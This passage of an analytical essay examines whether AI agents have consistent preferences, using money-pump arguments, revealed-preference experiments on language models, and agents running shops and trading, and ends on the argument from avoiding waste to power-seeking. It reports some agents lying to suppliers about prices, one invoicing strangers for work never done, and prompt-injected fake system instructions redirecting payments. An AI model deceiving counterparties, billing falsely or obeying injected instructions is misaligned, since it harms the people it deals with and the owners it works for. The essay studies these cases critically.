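*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) instead starts from preferences, in the form of an agent's ranking of probability distributions over outcomes. It finds that a complete and transitive ranking isn't enough to guarantee that an optimal policy exists. If the ranking also meets a consistency condition, step-by-step relations characterize the optimal policies, much as the Bellman equation does for numerical values.

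Wentworth is right that the theorem doesn't need a good that the agent always wants more of. But Byrnes's example shows that besides having a notion of time, we must decide when two histories end in the same state. Byrnes acknowledged that, since physics never destroys information, we could in principle restate "I prefer never to use my little finger" as an absurdly complicated preference about air molecules on 1 January 2050. He considered this an irrelevant technicality, because many paths lead to the same end point as far as anyone can measure. Someone who cares what a ledger of past events will contain on that date could do anything for 25 years and then hack into the ledger. If nobody can alter the ledger, Byrnes would call a preference about its contents a preference about the path.

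This is a good partial answer to keith_wynroe. We can settle some cases by looking at what an agent can undo or cover up, which is a fact about the world, without having to say which differences are interesting. This won't work in every case, since an agent may care about differences that an observer can't measure.

The resource also provided something that final states don't. The pizza committee with vetoes won't swap pepperoni for mushroom plus a cent, or mushroom for pepperoni plus a cent, though it will take a free cent. If we consider only its choices among final states, they force this chain:

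pepperoni ≥ mushroom + 1¢ ≥ mushroom ≥ pepperoni + 1¢ ≥ pepperoni

All four must be equal, so the theorem describes the committee as indifferent to both the topping and the cent. We can say the committee misses a gain only if we already know it wants the cent.

### Uncertainty and near misses

Wentworth and Lorell consider the lack of uncertainty the most important simplification in their toy theorem. They think it would be easy to let actions have random results, but uncertainty about the present state "completely destroys the proof". An agent that can't see the whole state can't look up the value of its current state, and it may want to use a step to store information for later. The theorem also doesn't derive the agent's probabilities from its choices. When a reader suggested in 2025 that local inconsistencies might correspond to wasted energy, the reply was that the area was ripe for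 more realistic theorems.

According to the paper, the result extends easily to policies that are only approximately optimal. If a policy always comes within ε of the best available value, a direct reversal between two states means their values differ by at most ε instead of being equal.

Small errors can add up along a chain of choices. Suppose there are 100 final states, worth 0 to 99 points. Wherever n+1 is the best state available, the policy picks n, and in one place it correctly picks 99 over 0. These choices form a circle through all 100 states, so by the exact theorem the policy is optimal only if all the states are equally good. Yet it never loses more than 1 point, and it clearly favours high values over low ones. If each choice loses at most ε, the values of N states in a circle can differ by as much as (N − 1)ε, so a long circle of small mistakes is weak evidence that an agent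 has no goal.

For imperfect agents, measuring the degree of coherence is more useful than a pass-or-fail test. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) calls a policy more coherent the more consistently its future returns influence its present choices. It compares the policy with one that favours actions according to those returns. The result depends on how strongly we assume returns should influence each choice.

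*Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* compares two ways of generating a policy. The first is to draw a reward function at random and choose one of its optimal policies, and the second is to draw a policy at random. The more likely a policy is under the first method relative to the second, the more coherent it is. Every policy is optimal for some reward function, but the score can still distinguish between policies because some are optimal for many more reward functions than others. The score depends on which reward functions we consider likely, and the post also tries a version for simple ones.

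## Experiments: how consistent are the trade-offs of people and language models?

A shopper's receipts can reveal an inconsistency even to someone who has no idea what the shopper likes. Suppose a shopper makes these two purchases:

| Week | Rice, per bag | Beans, per can | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $3 | 1 bag, 4 cans | $14 | $9 |
| 2 | $4 | $2 | 3 bags, 1 can | $14 | $12 |

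In week 1 the shopper could have bought the second basket and had $5 left for more food. If more food is better, the first basket must therefore be better than the second. In week 2 the shopper could have bought the first basket and had $2 left, so the second must be better than the first. No utility function that rises with the amount of food fits both purchases.

As in the earlier example with two bundles, a trader can sell the shopper the more expensive basket each week and buy the cheaper one in the market. The trader makes $5 in week 1 and $2 in week 2, a total profit of $7. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, divide this profit by what the shopper spent and call the result the money pump index. Here the index is 7 ÷ 28, or 25%.

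Longer cycles work the same way. A purchase reveals a preference for one basket over another if the other basket cost no more at the time. A violation is a chain of such preferences that returns to its starting basket and includes at least one rejected basket that was strictly cheaper than the one bought instead. By Afriat's theorem (1967), a finite set of purchases fits some continuous utility function that rises with the amounts of the goods if and only if it contains no such cycle. Economists call this no-cycle condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

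GARP is less demanding than the condition for a potential function plus money, because it allows the value of an extra dollar to change from one purchase to the next. For example, the buyer who got a pay rise satisfies GARP. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) therefore describes two notions of money pump, each matching a different kind of utility maximization. The money pump index covers only cycles that violate GARP.

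Many studies report Afriat's efficiency score instead. To calculate it, we shrink every budget by the same factor until the cycle disappears. A perfect score is 1. The rice and beans purchases score 12/14, or about 0.86, because with any less money in week 2, the shopper couldn't have afforded the first basket. The score depends only on the first link in the cycle to break, so the $5 that the shopper wasted in week 1 doesn't affect it. Echenique and colleagues construct three purchases that score 1 even though a trader could extract almost everything the consumer spent.

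### Households with real money

The same paper applies the index to the food purchases of 494 households at four supermarkets in a Midwestern US city from 1991 to 1993. The economists grouped the purchases by brand into 26 four-week periods and searched each household's record for cycles of up to four purchases. They found a cycle in 396 households, and all but one of these households had a cycle of two purchases.

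The pumps were small, at about 6% of spending, or $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213. They may not have been real, because the data contain shelf prices, and errors as large as the typical coupon discount could explain every violation. The test that allows for these errors tends to miss real violations, but it rejected consistency for about 5% of the cycles only when the economists assumed errors a fifth of that size.

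Simulated shoppers who divided the same budgets at random violated GARP much less often than the real ones, with only three or four violators out of 494 on average. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that random spending almost always passes when there are enough goods. A shopper who spends a random share on each of many goods is, on average, much like one who spends a fixed share on each, and spending fixed shares maximizes a utility function. Passing a test with many goods is therefore weak evidence that a shopper has stable preferences.

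Experiments can avoid this problem by using few goods and budgets that cross often. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran one in which participants from 1,182 Dutch households could win real money. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided tokens between a red account and a blue one, at an exchange rate a computer picked at random. Participants whose consistency scores were one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth. Choi and colleagues report that this difference remained after they accounted for income, education and family structure, and changed little when they also accounted for past income, risk tolerance and personality.

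So consistency in an artificial task predicts something about people's real finances. But people who are careful with tokens may also be careful with their savings, in which case the inconsistency itself may have cost them little. Neither study shows that traders money-pumped the less consistent households, and neither compares buying prices with selling prices.

### Budgets and rankings for language models

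Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT similar budgets in 2023 and found that its choices were largely consistent with utility maximization. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four models with human subjects and with random choice on 25 budget decisions. All four models had higher efficiency scores than random choice. Qwen scored higher than people in choices about sharing, and Llama scored lower in choices about risk.

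*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the wider results as rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others, and warns against treating them as evidence of a stable utility function. The budgets are also imaginary, so a model that wastes part of its budget on one question has no less to spend on the next. Good scores may soon be easier to get, since *Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests using GARP violations in training as well as evaluation.

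The best-known experiment doesn't use budgets. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the questions. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and fitted these numbers so that

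P(model picks x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% when the two averages are equal and approaches 100% as x's average rises further above the other. If a model chose at random between each pair, three outcomes would form a cycle a quarter of the time. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted choices better in larger models.

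To get exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities of different amounts N of each good X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

If the curve for lives saved is ln(N) in one country and ln(N) + 2.3 in another, one life in the second country is worth about ten in the first, because ln(10) is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o's exchange rate was roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

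These rates don't test whether indirect exchange rates multiply to the direct one. All the equivalent amounts come from a single fitted scale, so they must agree along every route. If a model's trade-offs were inconsistent, the scale would fit its answers less well, but the resulting exchange rates would still look consistent. The models also didn't give anything up. Each prompt described two states of the world, and the model picked the one it preferred.

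The rates also depend heavily on wording. In an online discussion, a critic reran the released code and got a rate of about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life. When each option also stated who would die, the rate fell to 1.7. The critic pointed out that the models might read the original wording as a choice between two pieces of news. News that an American has recovered from malaria implies that an American caught malaria, which is more surprising and worrying than the same news from Nigeria. The paper's first author replied that the prompts were meant to compare states of the world, but agreed that the models don't have a single utility function. He also said that letting them reason first brought the rates much closer to one. Other researchers found that GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally across nationalities when it could pick a neutral option.

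Models' rankings of outcomes seem to be more reliable than their trade-off rates. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models with four kinds of outcomes. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* uses a related method to estimate how models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 rank people, companies and countries. It has no quantities or prices, so it can't show whether the models would trade consistently.

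Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, separated the order of a model's preferences from their strength. They asked twelve models to pick investments described by an average return and a measure of risk. The models' choices were transitive or very nearly so. But the strength of a preference could change when an investment moved to a different position in the list, or when a third investment was added that was worse than one of the others on both return and risk. These shifts changed the model's choice only when two investments were nearly tied.

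A reservation price measures the strength of a preference. If that strength depends on the order of the list, so does the price at which the two options tie, even if the model would rank them the same way in either order. A trader who controls the order can exploit the difference in price.

### Asking for prices directly

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the resource claim so far in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences and asked for dollar amounts in two ways. One question asked for the most the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. The other described two offers with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

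Suppose a model answers that someone would pay up to $300 for room A and $380 for room B. If the rooms cost $250 and $300, A is $50 below the person's limit and B is $80 below it. B could therefore cost $30 more before the person became indifferent between the rooms. If the model is asked directly how much more B could cost and answers $60, that is $30 more than its earlier answers imply.

Ford and colleagues also compared the direct answer for two offers with the sum of the answers along a route through a third. This tests path independence, the condition for a potential function. They asked each question 15 times in separate conversations and compared the averages. If a model's answers were consistent, only about 5% of comparisons would fail by chance.

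| Model | Direct answer disagrees with indirect route | Direct answer disagrees with separate valuations | Misfit for flights | Misfit for hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% | 4.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% | 2.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% | 4.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% | 3.0% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% | 4.9% | 36.0% |
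| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% | 5.0% | 44.9% |

The misfit is the typical error, as a share of listed prices, that remains after choosing the best possible dollar value for every item. For apartments it was 1.6–6.1%. Qwen seems the most consistent in the first two columns but has the largest misfit for hotels. Its answers probably varied more from run to run, which would make real disagreements harder to detect.

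So no single list of dollar values fits any of the six models' answers, though one comes close for flights and apartments. In 2.1–12.5% of the comparisons, the separate valuations clearly favoured one offer and the direct answer clearly favoured the other. In a small extra test that split changes into different numbers of steps, every model's direct answers disagreed more with routes of 8 or 16 steps than with routes of 2.

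An agent that would make each swap in either direction at these prices would be open to a money pump, because the prices don't always add up to zero around a loop of swaps. However, the models were estimating what someone else would pay, and they never saw their earlier answers. An agent that kept a record of its prices might notice the conflict. The researchers also didn't ask people the same questions, and people's valuations are known to change with the framing.

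*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated how much language models would pay for hotel features from their choices between rooms. Some smaller models were so biased by the order of the options that the researchers couldn't fit a price model to their choices. The larger models gave similar results when the order was reversed, but were still somewhat biased.

The simplest pump works on an agent whose buying price for a good is higher than its selling price. People usually show the opposite pattern, called the endowment effect, and demand more to sell a thing than they would pay to buy it. This positive bid-ask gap can make them miss gains, but it doesn't let anyone pump them. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked language models, including small ones such as Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, for the most they would pay and the least they would accept for ordinary consumer goods.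 With neutral wording, all the models tested had lower selling prices than buying prices on average.

An agent with a negative gap like this loses $2 each time it buys a mug for $12 and sells it back for $10. The models lost no money because the questions were hypothetical, and a model might answer differently if its input included the earlier purchase. But if the models traded at the prices they gave, they would fail the test that people with an endowment effect pass.

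*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured the payments that six models would accept for various inconveniences. Five of them wanted similar amounts for waiting an extra hour and for walking an extra 5 km, which takes about an hour. This is a rough sign that their price for walking is consistent with their price for time. But models also turned down money offered for no wait at all, explaining that the offer was suspicious. This answer alone doesn't show whether an agent is sensibly cautious about the offer or doesn't treat money as a resource.

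### Does a preferred outcome buy any effort?

None of these models had money to lose, but a model can vary how hard it works on a task. If its ranking of outcomes reflected how much it would give up for each one, it should work harder for an outcome it ranks high than for one it ranks low.

Zhou and Ackerman tested this with essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Each model did each task once for an outcome it had ranked high and once for an outcome it had ranked low. Three other language models then judged the two pieces of work without knowing which was which.

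Leaving out ties, the judges preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. But the models could do better, since the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt stressed the importance of doing well. The models also responded to some consequences, and did worse work when winning would fund something harmful.

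A model may have doubted that the sponsor existed, or may have learned to do its best on any legitimate task. Either would explain the result even if the model's ranking was meaningful. But the ranking didn't predict what the model would give up to get an outcome, and the resource argument requires preferences that predict such trade-offs.

### Inconsistency and random variation

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses "incoherence" differently, to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance between runs. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. If a model always answers 14, all its error is bias, so its incoherence is zero. If it answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half, its average answer is right, so all its error is variance and its incoherence is 100%. In the paper's experiments, this share changed differently on easy and hard tasks as models became more capable.

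The pizza agent is perfectly coherent in this sense if it always pays $1 for the same swap, even though it loses $3 every round. Conversely, a model with one consistent set of average prices can vary a lot between runs. The measure also requires a right answer, whereas a money pump requires only that the agent's choices conflict with each other.

Random variation can produce cycles in a small sample of choices, so an experimenter has to rule it out. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) ruled it out for seven open-weight models. Suppose a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If its choices come from one ranking plus independent noise of the same kind for every option, it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 60% would break this rule even though the majority choices contain no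 cycle.

All seven models broke the rule more often than noise could explain, including when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit. It picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Violations also appeared outside moral questions, when models compared the populations of US cities.

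Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several consistent rankings. In their fits, the effective number of rankings ranged from one to nearly five, depending on the model and the subject. This account only describes the choices, and in several cases a single ranking fitted best even though the choices broke the rule, so switching can't be the whole explanation.

A model that switches resembles the pizza committee, except that no member has a veto. One committee member values pepperoni at $2 more than mushroom, and another values it at $1 less. Nobody can pump the committee when either member can veto a trade. But suppose a coin toss decides which member answers each offer. A trader can keep offering pepperoni for mushroom plus $1.99 until the first member answers, then keep offering mushroom for pepperoni plus 99 cents until the second does. The committee ends up with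 the mushroom pizza it started with and $2.98 less.

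## Observation: AI agents that handle money

The trader who took $2.98 from that committee knew both members' prices and could repeat each offer until the right member answered. Developers and researchers have now given language models real shops, bank accounts and shopping lists, so we can look for such opportunities outside thought experiments. An agent with inconsistent prices loses money to a trader only if:

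- the trader can find a losing cycle;
- someone offers the agent every step of it;
- each round earns the trader more than the trades cost; and
- neither the agent nor its developer changes the agent's behaviour after the first loss.

### What it costs to run a pump

Suppose an AI agent buys coffee for an office. It will pay $4 to swap a case of brand A for brand B and $3 to swap B for C, and it will swap C back for A if it receives $5. Each round earns the trader 4 + 3 − 5 = $2. Delivering a case costs the trader 50 cents, which leaves 50 cents after three deliveries. If the trader also spent $10 worth of time finding out the agent's prices, the total profit in dollars after n rounds is

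n × (2 − 3 × 0.50) − 10 = 0.5n − 10

The trader breaks even after 20 rounds, or 60 swaps. If someone checks the office's accounts after 10 rounds and stops the agent, the office has lost $20 and the trader has lost $5. If a delivery costs 70 cents, the pump is never profitable. But if the agent swaps 100 cases at a time on the same terms, the trader earns $50 a round and recovers the cost of the search immediately.

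Finding the best money pump can take many offers, because the trader doesn't start with a list of the agent's reservation prices. A hundred products give 9,900 possible swaps, and the trader may need several offers to find the agent's price for each. With the full list, a computer can find the best pump almost instantly.

Most shops also don't offer the swaps needed to expose an inconsistency. A shop buys cola from a wholesaler and sells it to customers, and the wholesaler rarely buys it back. As in the models of planning, an inconsistency can stay hidden if the same alternatives never come up again. The simplest losing cycle for a shop is to buy something and sell it for less.

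### A shop in an office

In 2025, an AI agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up the shop with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The first instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers about a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. It was told to make a profit but lost money.

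The biggest loss came from metal cubes, which became popular after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten one. The agent bought many of them and sold them for less than it had paid. If it buys a cube for $80 and sells it for $60, it has no cube, as before, and $20 less, which fits the definition of a money pump. But the agent had quoted prices without doing any research, so it could have had consistent preferences and not known that it was losing money.

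Showing an agent what it paid for its stock should stop it from selling at a loss if it only lacked that figure, but not if it has circular preferences. The second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes this change among several others. Anthropic made the cost of stock always visible to the agent, instructed it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, and switched to newer models. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. We can't attribute the improvement to any single change, but it fits missing information better than circular preferences.

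The agent also lost money when customers talked it into discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked whether a 25% staff discount made sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to agree to requests. An agent that values happy customers might count a discount as money well spent, like the traveller who enjoys flying in a circle, but it would still be failing at the job it was given.

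The agent also missed gains. A customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, but the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind and didn't act on the offer. An agent with a wide bid-ask gap might also refuse a good offer, but nothing suggests that this agent considered $100 too low.

The closest thing to an inconsistent trade-off appeared after Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It seems to have been easier to get a dollar from the shop as a refund than as a discount, so a customer who noticed could have asked for refunds instead. However, Anthropic doesn't report the reasons for the refunds, and some may have been justified.

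Employees looking for an arbitrage opportunity also tried to buy gold bars from the shop below the market price. This needs only one bad price, because the buyer can resell the gold elsewhere. Persuasion was even easier, because people could simply ask for things without mapping the agent's preferences. Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test a similar agent in their newsroom, and according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock. Futurism reports that the agent started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

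### A simulated year of trading

Simulations let researchers watch many more trades. In the original *Vending-Bench* benchmark (Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in long digressions from which they rarely recovered. The failures weren't clearly linked to when a model's context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) filled up, so they don't seem to come from a lack of memory. Mistakes like these could ruin even an agent with perfectly consistent prices.

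The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives each model $500 and one simulated year, and scores it on its final bank balance. Some suppliers charge unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports average balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

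All four made a large profit, so current models can handle a year of trading without losing their starting capital to hostile suppliers. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times the best of these results. This shortfall is a kind of waste, but it doesn't show that the models' prices conflict. An agent with a fixed value for each product will also earn less than it could if it never finds the cheapest supplier.

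Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, did worse than several older models. A Chinese report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), puts it in 12th place. Its orders were too small to get wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. It also suspected throughout that it was being tested. When a supplier went out of business, it thought this was a trap, and it recalled details of the benchmark from a paper. A model that believes the money is imaginary may not treat it as a resource at all, so its balance is poor evidence of how it would spend real money.

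The models in these simulations also exploited suppliers by lying to them. Opus 5.5 told a supplier that it was paying $1.00 per soda elsewhere when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. In another run, it claimed that its previous distributor had charged about 79% of the prices it had really paid. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers too. Such a lie takes one email and works even on a supplier whose preferences are entirely consistent, so someone who wants an agent's money will usually try lying before looking for a cycle of trades to exploit.

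### Agents that shop and bargain for people

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which assistant agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers and other agents represented the businesses. A suitable order was valued at twice its average price, and the customer's gain was that value minus the price paid. An order missing even one required item or feature was worth nothing.

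Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received. First proposals won 60–100% of the time and third proposals almost never did, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Suppose an order usually costs $15 and is valued at twice that, $30. If an assistant accepts a suitable $18 offer just before a $13 one arrives, it gains $12 instead of $17.

Such an assistant would choose between A and B by whose offer came first, so businesses profit by answering quickly. Yet nobody could use it as a money pump, because it stops trading once it has bought dinner. It resembles the pizza committee, which missed gains by keeping whichever topping it already had.

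When the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the longer lists led some models to contact worse businesses, and that customers then lost out because the models tended to take the first offer they received.

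They also tested false claims by putting invented awards, or text that posed as system instructions, in some businesses' descriptions. The fake instructions often redirected all of the payments by GPT-4o and two small open models, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. So these losses came from poor search and susceptibility to false claims. That susceptibility varied greatly between the models, all of which are now more than a year old.

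In December 2025, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had Claude agents buy and sell real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. Each agent learned its owner's wishes from an interview of less than ten minutes, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Since each deal involves two agents, each agent averaged only 5.4 deals, most of them for unrelated items, so an agent with circular preferences would have had little chance to trade around a full cycle.

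Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 represented some of the employees. The larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, bargained better, getting $2.68 more on average when selling the same item and paying $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. One employee ended up with a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned because his agent didn't know he had it.

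The bike example suggests how many copies of an agent could create a money pump. A company's purchasing agent might pay $65 for a bike while its sales agent, in another conversation, sells one for $38. A trader who deals with both would make $27, although each agent trades only once. In laboratory tests, the same model has already given conflicting prices in separate conversations. A company could prevent such losses by giving its agents a shared price list or a record of each other's deals.

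### Businesses with hardly any customers

Two experiments in late 2026 gave agents real money and let them choose their own business. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing, spent $360 on transactions and used about $2,800 worth of computing. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the time. One sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs then cancelled the invoices.

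In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three newer models started 15 businesses, and every business lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business began on 30 November with $1,000. GPT-6.2 Astra lost an average of $89 per business, Claude Fable 5.2 $203 and Gemini 4 Neon $256. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales but spent more on advertising than it earned. Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent little.

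The agents bought advertisements that brought in too few customers, a common mistake in new businesses run by people. No one led the agents through a cycle of trades that exploited circular preferences. Three days is also a short time to recover the cost of starting a business, so a loss needn't mean the spending was wasteful.

### Small accounts and close supervision

None of these reports describes a loss that we can trace to circular preferences. This is weak evidence that the agents' preferences are consistent, because exploiting a cycle would have earned so little. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports total sales of just over $14,000 from seven vending machines. A money pump that took 1% of those sales would have earned about $140, which would hardly pay for a day spent looking for it. With sales of $100 million a year, 1% would be $1 million, and someone would probably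 look for a pump.

Anthropic's employees spent months trying to trick their shop's AI agent, mostly for fun, and persuasion worked. But we don't know whether anyone searched systematically for a cycle of trades. The agent also had protection that a more independent one might lack. In the shop's second phase, it couldn't make payments itself, so it had to ask a human before every purchase, and staff stepped in when its plans went wrong.

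An agent with large holdings and a free choice of trades would attract more skilled opponents and could lose more before anyone noticed. But it could also compare offers from many sellers, refuse to deal again with someone who had cheated it, or pay for advice. We can learn little from a small, supervised shop about which of these effects would be stronger.

### Waste that nobody collects

An agent can lose a resource even if no trader ever finds the agent, as Wentworth's *E. coli* does when it wastes energy as heat. Inside a cell, one enzyme can use energy to turn a molecule into another while a second enzyme turns it back, which biochemists call a futile cycle. The cell ends up with the same molecules and less usable energy, as in a money pump. But another creature could collect that energy only by rebuilding the cell's metabolism, which no series of trades can do.

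Competition can still remove the waste. Suppose a mutation shuts down a futile cycle, and cells with the mutation leave 1% more descendants per generation. If the two groups start out equal in number, the mutants outnumber the wasteful cells by about 145 to 1 after 500 generations, since 1.01^500 ≈ 145. One design replaces another without any single cell detecting a loss or changing its behaviour, so the improvement doesn't depend on the conditions that let a trader exploit an agent.

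Selection doesn't always minimize waste, though, because saving energy is only one way to leave more descendants. When sugar is plentiful, fast-growing *E. coli* release acetate from which they could have extracted more energy, apparently because growing quickly matters more than using each molecule of sugar fully. Some animals use futile cycles to produce heat.

### Selection by cost per task

AI developers and their customers also choose between designs, and they pay for wasted computing whether or not anyone exploits it. Andon Labs' figures for a simulated year with one vending machine include the fees for running the model:

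| Model | Average final balance | Fees for running the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |

GPT-6 Sol dominates Opus 5.5 on this test because it earns more and costs less, so a buyer who cared only about earnings and fees would have no reason to use Opus. Neither GPT model dominates the other. Astra costs $706 more in fees than Sol but ends with $1,087 more in the account. If the money were real, Astra would be worth the extra fees, but a buyer with only $200 for fees would have to use Sol.

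The same pressure applies to general-purpose work. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Claude Fable 5.2 led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in November 2026 with a score of 65, at an average of $26.54 and 45 minutes per task. It produced almost four times as much text as the median model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that its price already can't be justified for many tasks. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that it is considerably cheaper than its predecessor.

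These choices reward cheap success on the tasks that people measure, but they needn't lead a model to pay the same price for an extra success on every task. Suppose a model spends $2 on each coding problem and $2 on each contract it reviews. Spending another dollar per coding problem would solve 10 more in every 100, while spending a dollar less per contract would spoil one more review in every 100. If every success is worth the same, moving a dollar from each contract to a coding problem gains nine successes per 100 pairs of tasks at no extra cost. If a rival divides its spending the same way but gets the same results for half the price, customers switch to it and the inconsistency survives. Only a competitor that divided its spending better would create pressure to fix the inconsistency, and only among customers who add up their results across both kinds of work.

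Developers may also be saving a different resource from the one the agent handles. In the vending benchmark, models are told that only their bank balance counts, so an agent loses nothing by spending $5 of computing to save $1 on crisps. The owner loses money and may switch to a cheaper model or limit computing, but the agent doesn't learn to compare the two costs from either change.

Customers can make those comparisons themselves. O'Shei recommends trying cheap models first and calling an expensive one only when they fail. A company that used the same value per success to set all its limits would have a consistent price for computing, even if none of its models had one.

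## The inference to AI risk: power-seeking, goal scope and time horizon

A consistent price for computing is nothing to be afraid of. Omohundro went from avoiding waste to a chess machine that builds a spaceship to collect resources, and an argument like his needs several steps to get that far:

1. Advanced AI systems will use resources without waste.
2. An agent that wastes no resources has consistent prices for outcomes.
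3. Those outcomes will include the state of the wider world, far into the future.
4. Whatever the agent's prices are, power would almost always help it get outcomes it values.
5. The agent will therefore seek power, and enough of it that people permanently lose control.

Pressure to cut costs supports the claim that the agent will avoid waste, at least in work that customers measure. An agent that avoids waste will have consistent prices if it also takes every sure gain and its wealth doesn't affect its prices. But such an agent could care only about a single room, want nothing beyond next week and have no use for power. The steps to broad goals, long time horizons and power-seeking therefore need separate support.

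### Using a resource well and wanting more of it

Suppose an agent must keep a room at 20°C overnight. It can run a heat pump for $2 or an electric heater for $6. It could also run the heat pump, spend another $1 to break into a neighbour's battery, and sell the stolen power for $50. An agent that wants to spend as little as possible only runs the heat pump. An agent that always wants more money also steals and sells the power, and ends the night $47 ahead. Neither agent wastes anything by its own standards, but only the second has a use for surplus money.

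In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes a similar agent, whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the milk. Even an agent that would like more of a resource may not pursue it. Gallow could do a lot with a billion dollars but isn't trying to become a billionaire, because the time it would take is worth more.

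This creates a dilemma for the resource argument. If we assume that more of the resource is always better, we are assuming resource-seeking rather than deriving it from consistency. If we don't assume this, a losing cycle may not matter to the agent, as with the warehouse robot that had more charge than it needed, and we then have no reason to expect consistent prices.

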